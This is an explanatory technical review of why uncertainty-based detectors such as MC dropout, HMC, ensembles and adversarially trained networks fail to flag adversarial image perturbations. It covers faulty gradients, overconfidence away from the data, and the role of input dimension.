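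Where an attack ends matters more than how many steps it takes, so Li and Gal's targeted attack is only an apparent counterexample. It took 40 steps and left the dropout networks uncertain. The altered images formed a smooth series from the original digit to a 0, and the networks became confident only when the image looked like a 0. Most of the series therefore lay between two classes, where high entropy is expected.

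This is still some of the best evidence in favour of dropout. If a model becomes confident only when a 7 really looks like a 0, its confidence is reasonable and the attack has arguably failed. But the result doesn't carry over to other attacks. Feng and colleagues' MC dropout detector did much worse than random guessing on MNIST after 40 steps of PGD.

The choice of target may account for part of the difference. Li and Gal's attack aimed to have every digit classified as a 0, even when another wrong class was closer. An untargeted attack can get a 4 classified as a 9, which probably takes a smaller change and leaves more of the allowed perturbation for raising the model's confidence. The networks and training losses also differed, so testing this explanation would require running both attacks on the same network.

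Li and Gal used one-step attacks of size up to 0.5, and Rawat and colleagues also showed detailed results for FGSM at 0.5. A change of that size can turn any image uniformly grey, so high uncertainty at that size doesn't show that the detector can catch attacks that leave the image easy to recognise.

### Did faulty gradients weaken the attacks?

Errors in computing gradients can make a vulnerable network appear almost immune to attack. Feng and colleagues found such errors in two related studies of classification accuracy, by Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022). The studies' code averaged the gradients of separate models, and the models' large logits made many of those gradients exactly zero. Since the sign of zero is zero, the attack left the affected pixels unchanged.

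The studies had reported 97.0% accuracy on MNIST for an HMC network under PGD, but with corrected gradients and 40 steps, accuracy was 2.2%. For a variational network, it fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. In a third study, Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed each gradient from one randomly chosen model instead of the average. Correcting this and other settings lowered accuracy under FGSM from 44.2% to 24.0% at a radius of 0.16.

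These studies measured accuracy, but the same faults would mislead anyone testing a detector. If an attack stalls before crossing the decision boundary, the model stays correct but becomes somewhat less certain, and that rise in uncertainty looks like successful detection.

But faulty gradients explain few of the favourable detection results. Rawat and colleagues averaged the prediction over 100 sampled models before computing the gradient, as Feng and colleagues recommend. Their attack was weak because it took only one step, not because its gradient was wrong. Li and Gal do not say how their attack handled the randomness of dropout, so a faulty gradient may have weakened it.

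Malinin and Gales's adversarially trained prior network is the hardest case to settle. To evade its detector, they swapped the Dirichlet parameters of the predicted class and the second most likely class, then used the swapped distribution as the attack's target. A perfect match would change the label without changing any uncertainty score. With a radius of 40 and up to 100 steps of MIM, this attack reached its target class almost every time against the plain network, but only 40% of the time against the adversarially trained one. Detection AUROC for the prior networks fell by only about 10 percentage points.

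That objective is stricter than necessary, because an attacker can succeed with any wrong class that has low uncertainty and has no reason to reproduce one exact distribution. An easier objective might have succeeded more often.

The network's gradients may also have been uninformative. A common check is to build the attack on another model and see whether it works better than a direct attack. Malinin and Gales ran transfer attacks between models, and these worked worse than direct attacks. But the models were all the same kind of network, trained from different random starts. If this kind of training hides useful gradients, all of them would share the problem, so the result does not rule out uninformative gradients.

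### Do averages hide confident errors?

Li and Gal, and Rawat and colleagues, showed that uncertainty rose with attack strength, but detection can be poor even when average uncertainty rises. Suppose every clean image has an entropy of 0.10 nats. An attack raises 60 images to 0.60 nats and lowers another 40 to 0.01. The attacked images average 0.36 nats, more than three times the clean average, but the AUROC is only 60% because any threshold that accepts the clean images also accepts the 40 confident errors.

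Rawat and colleagues also plotted individual images, which is more informative than plotting an average. But they made the attacked images in those plots by using FGSM on a separate network. The plots therefore show how Bayesian networks respond to a transferred one-step attack, and omit any confident errors that an iterative attack run directly on those networks would find.

Averages can also mix successful attacks with failed ones. Smith and Gal repeated their calculation using only images whose predicted labels had changed. For FGSM at a radius of 5/255, the AUROC with mutual information fell from 55.7% to 49.7%, so its small advantage disappeared. For BIM, the AUROC barely changed, going from 72.8% to 73.3%. The code errors affect all of these figures, but the comparison suggests that the apparent benefit under FGSM came from failed attacks.

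Smith and Gal also found the kind of region where confident errors occur. They trained an autoencoder to represent MNIST digits with two numbers and used it to map the dropout network's uncertainty. The network was generally uncertain far from the training digits, but the map had holes where the network was confident about meaningless shapes, including one it classified as a 2.

A random sample away from the data might rarely land in a hole where the model is overconfident, so the average uncertainty of such samples would remain high. But maximising the loss moves an input towards places where the model is confidently wrong. Smith and Gal found that combining several separately trained dropout networks removed some of the holes, but they left attacks on these ensembles to later work.

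## Is the overconfidence of the network to blame?

Overconfidence is part of the cause, specifically the network's high confidence on inputs unlike anything in its training data. When researchers trained networks to be less confident on such inputs, detection under PGD improved, on some datasets by a large margin. Poor calibration, meaning overconfidence on ordinary test images, is an unlikely cause because correcting it can leave detection unchanged.

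### Correcting poor calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and researchers choose the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on held-out clean images.

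With two classes, the confidence in the predicted class depends only on the size of the logit margin m:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|m|/T}}$$

Raising the temperature T lowers every confidence but never changes which of two images has the higher one. Suppose a clean image has a margin m of −4 and PGD has pushed another image to a margin of 6. At T = 1, the model's confidence is 98.2% on the clean image and 99.8% on the attacked one. At T = 4, they are 73.1% and 81.8%, so the attacked image still has the higher confidence. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same at every temperature. This also holds when the score is entropy, which depends only on |m|/T. Rounding is a minor exception, since a higher temperature can separate confidences that the computer had rounded to exactly 1.

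With more classes, the order can change, because confidence then depends on the top class's lead over every other class. Suppose there are ten classes. In image A, the top logit is 2 above one of the others and 20 above the remaining eight. In image B, it is 5 above all nine.

| Temperature | Confidence on A | Confidence on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 27.9% |

Temperature scaling can therefore help or harm a ten-class detector, depending on which pattern attacked images tend to have. At a very high temperature, the ranking depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit:

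$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

Here K is the number of classes and z̄ is the average logit. An attack that keeps raising the wrong class's logit will usually increase this lead too, so there is no general reason to expect a higher temperature to fix the detector. Dividing each member's logits by T before averaging the probabilities can also change an ensemble's ranking, even with two classes.

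### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of networks becomes arbitrarily confident far from the data. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

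The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The line can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. There, the top class's lead over any other class has the form aα + b. For almost every input a is positive, so the lead grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. If a = 2 and b = 0 in a two-class problem, the confidence is 88% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 5. Dividing the logits by a temperature only makes the confidence rise more slowly, and Hein and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling cannot detect these inputs.

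They also point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are limited to a fixed range, so α cannot grow forever. To measure how much scaling is needed in practice, they multiplied images of random noise by a growing α until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images had pixels outside the valid range, but at least 98.7% of them still had confidence above 95% after clipping, so the pixel limits don't prevent overconfidence.

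An attacker limited to a radius of 16/255, however, cannot multiply an image by 28, and the attacked image still looks like a house number. The effect of an attack within that radius depends on how steeply the logits change near the image, which the theorem does not cover. The MNIST network also needed the least scaling to become overconfident and the SVHN network needed the most, yet most detectors in the SDE-Net experiment failed sooner on SVHN. The comparison is loose because the MNIST network had a different architecture, but it does not support the idea that confidence far from the data determines how quickly the detectors degrade.

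### Lowering confidence away from the data

A more informative test is to reduce this confidence and see whether detection improves. Hein and colleagues trained each network in three ways. The first was ordinary training. In the second, half of each training batch was noise images, and the network learned to assign equal probability to every class on those images. The third also used noise images, but first ran 40 PGD steps on each one to find a nearby image on which the network was as confident as possible. The network then learned to be unsure about that image instead.

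None of the networks was trained on adversarial versions of real images. Hein and colleagues then attacked the test images with 80 PGD steps, twice as many as a pixel needs to move from its original value to the edge of the allowed region. The table gives the AUROC of a detector that thresholds confidence.

| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary training | Noise images | Attacked noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
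| MNIST | 0.3 | 35.8% | 54.9% | 69.2% |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 26.7% |

With ordinary training, the ranking was almost completely reversed on SVHN but only partly on MNIST, even though the SVHN radius was a third as large. This agrees with Kong and colleagues' finding that detection held up worse on SVHN. The reason is unclear from this comparison, because the SVHN network also had a different architecture and about seven times the error rate on clean images.

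Training on plain noise images lowered the SVHN network's average confidence on new noise images to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but its AUROC under attack was only 0.9%. The low confidence at random points did not extend to the points the attack found, which may also be why SDE-Net's noise-trained diffusion network gave so little protection on SVHN.

Adding a search for confident mistakes to training raised the SVHN figure to 77.8% and cut the network's average confidence on attacked images from 100% to 36.9%. On clean images, the error rate stayed at 3.5% and average confidence barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.8%. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same accuracy and confidence on clean images even though one is useless at detecting PGD and the other is fairly good at it. This is strong evidence that detection depends on the network's confidence away from the data rather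 than on the test set.

On CIFAR-10, the detector improved only from a reversed ranking to guessing, and on CIFAR-100 it remained much worse than guessing. The figures also combine attacks that changed the predicted label with those that failed to.

### When averaging over models helps

Bayesian networks and ensembles are supposed to solve the problem of overconfidence through disagreement among their models, but this works only if a perturbation that fools one model does not fool the others in the same way.

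To see when that holds, write the gradient of model i's logit margin as a part s that all the models share and a part r_i of its own. The gradient of the average margin over n models is:

$$\bar{g} = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

If the separate parts are independent and of similar length, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with 50 models it is about 14% as long as a single r_i. An attacker who follows the average gradient therefore gains little when s is zero, and the models keep disagreeing. A nonzero s lets the attacker push all the models towards the same wrong class, which lowers both disagreement and total entropy.

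*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives the best theoretical reason to expect s to be zero. Its argument applies to infinitely wide networks that fit the data perfectly, with data that lie on a flat surface in input space. The loss is zero everywhere on this surface, so it can rise only in directions that leave the surface. For each such network, there is another that fits equally well and has the opposite gradient in those directions. These gradients cancel when averaged over the posterior, so the expected gradient is zero even if each network is easy to fool on its own.

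Real networks have finite width and are imperfectly trained, and real data do not lie on a flat surface. The result also concerns the gradient at points on the surface, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient after leaving the surface. The experiments that seemed to confirm the theory are inconclusive because Feng and colleagues found faulty gradients in them. With the gradients corrected, PGD fooled an HMC network on nearly every MNIST image, which would be impossible if the attack's effects on the separate models had cancelled out.

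#### How closely do the models agree?

Feng and colleagues' detection results also put a limit on how far the models can disagree. In their MC dropout test on CIFAR-10, the averaged prediction gave the true class a probability of about one in a million for a typical error that passed the detector. An average of n probabilities cannot be that low if even one of them is large:

$$p_i \leq n\,\bar{p}$$

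With ten sampled models, no model could have given the true class a probability above one in 100,000. With 100, the limit would be one in 10,000. So in a typical accepted error, all the sampled models gave the true class almost no probability. If they had favoured different wrong classes, the total entropy would have been high and the detector would have rejected the image.

Dropout passes share most of their weights, so it is not surprising that they agree. Separately trained networks should have less in common, which may explain why the deep ensemble was the only method to avoid a rapid decline on SVHN in Kong and colleagues' experiment. Recording each member's prediction after every PGD step would test this directly, since an average cannot show when the members start to agree.

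### Is poor approximate inference the cause?

Alternatively, a true Bayesian posterior might stay uncertain under attack, and the usual approximations might lose this property. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proved a version of this claim for models that meet two conditions.

The first condition is that the model must classify every training image correctly with complete certainty, and its architecture must give the same prediction after any transformation that leaves the true label unchanged. Gal and Smith illustrate this with data on two concentric spheres, one for each class. If rotating an input doesn't change the model's prediction, one training point on each sphere is enough for the model to classify every point on both correctly.

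The second condition is that the model is uncertain about everything else. We call a two-class prediction confident if one class has a probability above 90%, which corresponds to an entropy below 0.33 nats. Because the model's output is continuous, each familiar image has a small neighbourhood in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all these neighbourhoods, the model's epistemic uncertainty must exceed 0.33 nats.

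An altered image cannot produce a confident mistake. If it is inside a neighbourhood, it keeps its correct label. If it is outside, its epistemic uncertainty is above 0.33 nats. Total entropy is never lower than epistemic uncertainty, so the prediction is not confident.

The theorem depends mostly on its second condition, which comes close to assuming the result. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not shown that a model meeting the theorem's conditions exists. Uncertainty would have to rise within the tiny distance between an adversarial example and its original, and they note that in some Bayesian models it may rise too slowly or not at all. The first condition is also hard to meet, since nobody can list every transformation that preserves the label of a photograph. Bortolussi and colleagues object that it is unclear how to check these conditions in practice.

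#### Experiments with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Gal and Smith tested the idea with HMC on artificial images. They trained an autoencoder to represent MNIST digits with two numbers, defined a probability distribution over those numbers for the digits 0, 1 and 4, and generated 5,000 training images from it. This let them calculate how likely any image was under the true distribution. Images became less likely as an attack proceeded, and the HMC network's mutual information was higher for less likely images.

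They then used MIM to attack an HMC network and an ordinary one, and compared the results with random noise of the same size.

| Network | Radius | Labels changed by MIM | Labels changed by noise | Entropy after MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

The ordinary network was uncertain when the attack had changed about half the labels and very confident once it had changed nearly all of them. The HMC network became less certain as the radius grew. On a separate map of MNIST digits, some regions far from the training images had low uncertainty under dropout but higher uncertainty under HMC. These comparisons suggest that crude approximations create some of the regions where an attack can produce confident errors.

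But the attack on the HMC network computed each gradient from a single newly sampled model, which makes it weaker than an attack on the averaged prediction. In Feng and colleagues' tests with averaged predictions, HMC detected PGD better than the approximate methods did, but still not well enough to be useful. Better inference seems to slow the collapse in uncertainty, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents the collapse. HMC's detection performance may also come with less stable labels, since random noise changed them three to eight times as often as it changed the ordinary network's.

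### Confidence in adversarially trained networks

If overconfidence on attacked images causes the failure, networks that are less confident on them should be better detectors. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov et al., 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architectures. It defined overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions.

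Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Their confidence was useless for separating PGD examples from clean images, whereas the confidence of the adversarially trained networks worked. On unattacked images, confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions about equally well for both kinds of network, so good performance on ordinary errors did not predict the failure under PGD.

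The calibration figures are harder to use. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had an average expected calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) of 67% on clean images, which is implausible for networks that are both accurate and confident. A network that is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 98% should have an error nearer 3%. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are less overconfident but not always better calibrated on clean data.

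Grabinski and colleagues also used Squares, an attack that makes random changes without using gradients. The ordinary networks detected it almost as well as the adversarially trained ones, and they suggest that adversarial training overfits to gradient-based attacks. A simpler explanation may be that Squares, like BIM-A, stops as soon as the label changes and so leaves the image near the decision boundary.

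Adversarial training lowers confidence, but it also makes the predicted label harder to change. Some of the robust networks also had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked. The comparison therefore supports overconfidence as a cause but does not separate its effect from the effects of these other differences.

#### Attacks on the entropy of robust networks

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, explain why adversarial training lowers confidence. Suppose that the true probability of a class is z and that an attacker can shift the model's probability by β. With two classes and unlimited data, the loss under attack is lowest when the model predicts:

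$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

If z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best prediction is 74%, and its entropy is 0.57 nats instead of 0.33. The lower confidence avoids a very large loss when an attack succeeds. Because the entropy starts higher, an attacker who wants low entropy must reduce it by more.

Ledda and colleagues ran score attacks for 150 iterations on 23 adversarially trained networks, once to lower the entropy of the network's prediction for each image and once to raise it. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the two entropies ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across networks, excluding one whose gradients they consider unreliable. If these figures are in nats, the largest possible gap is 2.30, so the attacker could control a substantial part of the range but not all of it. On ImageNet, the average gap ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91.

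A small distance doesn't make a network a good detector, because a network that gave every image the same entropy would have a distance of zero and detect nothing. The CIFAR-10 network with the smallest reliable distance had one of the highest entropies on clean images and classified only 52% of images correctly under attack.

A second experiment tested detection directly by mixing CIFAR-10 images with pictures of unfamiliar objects. It used a score attack with a radius of 8/255 to make the networks' predictions on the unfamiliar images look certain. AUROC fell from 82–84% to 64–68% for five of the six networks. For the sixth, it fell from 84.0% to 34.8%, although that network resisted label attacks about as well as some of the others. (A caption in the paper names the opposite attack, but that would have raised the entropy of the unfamiliar images and made them easier to detect.) Adversarial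 training therefore usually limits the damage, but a network that resists label attacks may still be vulnerable to score attacks. These tests used only entropy, so they do not show whether epistemic uncertainty would have been harder to manipulate.

### Training for low confidence along the attack

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, intervened on the suspected cause more directly. Standard adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the correct class everywhere within the radius. Their method teaches it to become unsure as an image moves in the direction of an attack. For a perturbation δ, the target probabilities are a mixture of the true label and an even split over the K classes:

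$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \cdot \text{onehot}(y) + (1 - \lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

With ten classes, the target probability of the true class falls to 41% at a tenth of the radius and to barely more than 10% at half the radius. Half of each training batch is clean images, so the network still learns to be confident about those.

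Stutz and colleagues used attacks optimised for high confidence in a wrong class, with up to 1,000 PGD steps and many restarts, and kept the most confident error that any attack found for each image. They set the detector's threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. The table gives the error rate on attacked images that passed this threshold. "Low-confidence training" is their method, and the smaller radius for each dataset is the one used in training.

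| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Low-confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |

Training networks to be less confident along attack directions prevented many confident errors on MNIST and SVHN, and on SVHN it did so even at twice the training radius. The standard adversarially trained MNIST network had learned to be confident right up to the edge of its training radius, so it failed completely just beyond it. These results are the clearest evidence that high confidence along the path of an attack defeats the detector, because detection improved when training lowered that confidence.

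The results also depended heavily on how thoroughly the attackers searched. On SVHN, the best single attack on the low-confidence network produced an error rate of 23.6% and the second best only 13.7%, compared with 39.1% for all the attacks combined. For the adversarially trained network, the best single attack reached 52.1%, compared with 56.0% for all the attacks combined. Stutz and colleagues found that 200 iterations were enough to attack adversarial training but that attacks on their own method needed up to 1,000, so a short test would have made their method look much safer than it was.

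On CIFAR-10, the method did slightly worse than adversarial training at the training radius, where it had taught the network to be unsure. The training attacks ran for 40 steps, so the longer test attacks may have found confident regions that training never reached. The network may also have been too small to learn low confidence in every direction around every image while staying confident on the images themselves.

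## How could higher dimension make wrong predictions more confident?

Small changes to many pixels can add up, which is the most direct way higher dimension could make wrong predictions more confident. If a network is nearly linear, their combined effect can push an image far past the decision boundary. Two other theories concern how data fill a high-dimensional space and which directions training leaves unconstrained. They explain why most images have a misclassified image nearby, but predict less about how confident the model will be in that error.

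| Argument | Dimension that matters | Main assumption | Predicts confident errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes add up | Input dimension | The logit margin is roughly linear in the pixels | Yes |
| Most points lie near any error set | Input or intrinsic dimension, depending on the theorem | Data spread evenly through a high-dimensional space | No, only errors |
| Training leaves some directions unconstrained | The gap between input and intrinsic dimension | Data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface | Only in one version |

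Kong and colleagues attributed the faster decline on SVHN to a higher intrinsic dimension. These arguments conflict on whether a higher intrinsic dimension should help the attacker.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with a linear model. Suppose that the logit margin is m = w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each of the d input values. As in a single PGD step, every change pushes the margin the same way, so an attack that uses the full radius ε shifts it by:

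$$\Delta m = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| \;\leq\; \varepsilon \sqrt{d}\,\|w\|_2, \qquad \|w\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^2}$$

The shift reaches this limit when all the weights have the same size. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the shift is about 80% of the limit.

Goodfellow and colleagues kept the average size of a weight fixed, so their shift grows in proportion to d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this to √d. Networks usually begin training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. This effectively fixes the weight norm ‖w‖₂. With a norm of 1, equal weights would each be 0.036 for 784 inputs and sum to 28. For 3,072 inputs, they would each be 0.018 and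 sum to 55.4, so roughly four times as many inputs allow twice the shift.

The effects of random noise mostly cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift in the margin is ε‖w‖₂, whatever the input dimension. A directed attack on 784 inputs can therefore shift the margin up to 28 times as far as random noise of the same size. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that noisy images caused detectors few problems.

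Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same √d growth for deep networks at random initialisation. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks with almost any arrangement of layers, but not residual networks, the family that SDE-Net comes from. The proof doesn't apply after training, because training changes the weights, but the growth persisted in their trained networks unless they used strong regularisation.

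#### From an error to a confident error

A linear model also shows when an error becomes a confident one. The smallest radius that takes an image to the decision boundary is:

$$r = \frac{|m|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Uncertainty peaks at this radius, as in the two-class example. It returns to the clean image's level at 2r, and beyond that the attacked image has lower uncertainty than the original.

Multiplying every weight by the same number, like temperature scaling, changes the model's confidence but not r. Higher dimension matters for a detector that ranks images by uncertainty because it can make r small compared with ε.

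Some deep networks, though nonlinear overall, are close to linear along the direction of an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues increased the size of an FGSM perturbation on an image of a 4 and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. Each logit followed a few nearly straight segments, and the predictions became extreme as the perturbation grew.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a learned centre, on the same 784 inputs. With a radius of 0.25, FGSM made it misclassify 55.4% of MNIST images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. The maxout network was 97.6% confident in its mistakes at the same radius. Since both networks had the same input dimension, this difference must come from the model. RBF networks are not an easy remedy, because they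 generalise poorly and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were hard to train.

Small changes can also add up across an ensemble if its members have learned similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and averaged them. FGSM examples made for the whole ensemble fooled it 91.1% of the time, and those made for only one member still fooled the ensemble 87.9% of the time. In another test, when a maxout network and a simple softmax classifier both misclassified an attacked image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A detector that relies on disagreement between models would have little to measure in such cases, although these tests recorded only predicted classes, not uncertainty.

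#### The MNIST and SVHN settings

The factor ε√d is the straight-line length of the largest perturbation. In the SDE-Net experiment, it was 8.4 on MNIST and 3.5 on SVHN, so the MNIST attack was 2.4 times as strong by this measure. SVHN's larger input would have allowed about twice the shift at equal radii, but its radius ε was only about a fifth of MNIST's.

If both networks had a weight norm of 1, equal weights and a clean margin of −4, the full MNIST attack would raise the margin to 4.4, giving the wrong class a probability of 98.8%. The full SVHN attack would raise it only to −0.5, leaving the model correct with 62% confidence. Each step was also weaker on SVHN, where it could shift the margin by at most 0.09, compared with 0.22 on MNIST. With these radii and step sizes, we would therefore expect slower failure on SVHN from input dimension alone, but failure was faster there.

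The two networks probably had different weight norms. MNIST images are almost pure black and white, so a network can separate the digits with fairly small weights. For photographs with half the contrast, a linear model needs weights twice as large to produce the same clean margin, so the same attack shifts that margin twice as far. The SVHN attack would have had the larger effect only if the SVHN network's weight norm was more than 2.4 times the MNIST network's. This is possible, but Kong and colleagues do not report the gradients needed to check it. Smaller clean margins on SVHN would also have made the attack easier.

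The linear argument also cannot explain any decline after the perturbation has reached its full size. In addition, a linear approximation is less reliable over larger distances. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the effect of input dimension with a radius of 0.08% of the pixel range, whereas the radii in the SDE-Net experiment were 30% and 6.3% if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

### How many dimensions does an attack need?

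If many small changes add up, an attacker who controls fewer input values should need to change each one more. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* For each image, they selected some of the 150,528 input values at random and let PGD change only those. The success rate against a ResNet-50 fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

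They also found a simple relation between the radius ε and the share s of the values that the attacker controls. Under the maximum norm, success depended almost entirely on εs, so an attacker who controlled a tenth of the values needed ten times the radius. Under straight-line distance, success depended on ε√s, so the same attacker needed only about 3.2 times the radius. Small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

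The linear model predicts both relations. Under the maximum norm, an attack can shift the output by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and a random tenth of the weights contributes a tenth of that sum on average. An attack with a large enough radius can therefore leave most pixels unchanged and still succeed.

The result weakens the idea that an attack needs every dimension, but it does not show that attacks work well in low dimension. A tenth of an ImageNet image is still about 15,000 values, five times as many as in a whole SVHN image. Godfrey and colleagues also chose the values at random, and an attacker who chose them carefully might need fewer.

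Fooling the detector could take more pixels than fooling the classifier. In the linear model, matching the clean image's confidence takes twice the shift needed to reach the decision boundary. At a fixed radius, this means controlling about twice as many values. An attacker who controls fewer pixels might therefore change the label but leave the model noticeably unsure. Godfrey and colleagues counted only label errors, so their results do not test this prediction.

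### Most points lie near any error set

The second argument is that errors can be rare yet close to typical points. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet when PGD moved points along the inner sphere, the nearest errors it found were on average only 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

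Errors can be this rare and still lie close to most points because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is near its equator, an effect called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's n coordinates sum to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500.

Suppose that a model misclassifies a share μ of the sphere. To keep errors as far as possible from the other points, it should gather them all into one cap around a pole. Even then, the average distance to the nearest error is only about:

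$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in 10 million increases the distance only to 0.23. This limit applies to every model, and Gilmer and colleagues found that trained networks came close to it.

The spheres have an intrinsic dimension of 499 in a 500-dimensional space. The two dimensions differ by only one, so high intrinsic dimension causes the effect here. This version of the argument supports the direction of Kong and colleagues' explanation, since errors move closer to the data as the data manifold gains dimensions.

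#### Errors without a prediction about confidence

In the theorem, each prediction is either right or wrong, but the same geometry applies to any set of points, including those where a model is confidently wrong. If these confident errors covered one ten-millionth of the inner sphere, they too would lie within 0.23 of a typical point on average. The theorem doesn't determine how many of a model's errors are confident, though. If a model were unsure wherever it was wrong, it would have no confident errors, even in 500 dimensions.

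Gilmer and colleagues found regions where their ReLU network was confident but wrong. It assigned some points to the inner sphere even though they were more than 2 units from the centre and the outer sphere has a radius of only 1.3. Because these points lie on neither sphere, the errors show how this network extrapolates and are not a consequence of the theorem.

High dimension makes small flaws easy to exploit, but it does not make them inevitable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with squared activations, which was better suited to the task because its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. After 50 million training points, the boundary lay entirely between the two spheres, so the network made no errors on either one. With one million training points, the same network made no observed mistakes on random samples, but its boundary crossed a sphere along most of the 500 axes.

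#### Do real images spread out enough?

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues removed the need for the classifier to make errors on clean data. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, restate their theorem for images in a cube with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the classifier assigns less than half the cube to a class, an image from that class is already misclassified or has an adversarial example within a straight-line distance ε, with a probability of at least:

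$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U is the highest probability density of the class. If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and a distance of 1 is enough for 99.3% of images. In 3,072 dimensions, that distance is a typical change of 0.018 per pixel. This version depends on input dimension because a fixed distance becomes a smaller change per pixel as the number of pixels grows.

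Real images do not fill the cube evenly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, which concentrates images in an ever smaller part of the space. They therefore attribute the problem to the classifiers rather than the data.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues quantified this objection by drawing a box around the images of each class and estimating its volume. For 32 by 32 colour photographs of vegetable seeds, the average class had a volume of about e^(−0.80 × 3072), or roughly 10^(−1067) of the cube. U must then be at least 10^1067, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by half its range.

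The volume is a rough estimate, because they had to create tens of thousands of altered copies of the images to calculate it. But even if the exponent were far off, the theorem would still be uninformative for small attacks. A concentrated distribution does not guarantee safety either. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a proof by Pal and colleagues that robust classification is possible if the classes are concentrated and sufficiently far apart, but the second condition is hard to check for real images. They still found that attacks needed less distortion per pixel at higher resolution, but they did not establish the cause.

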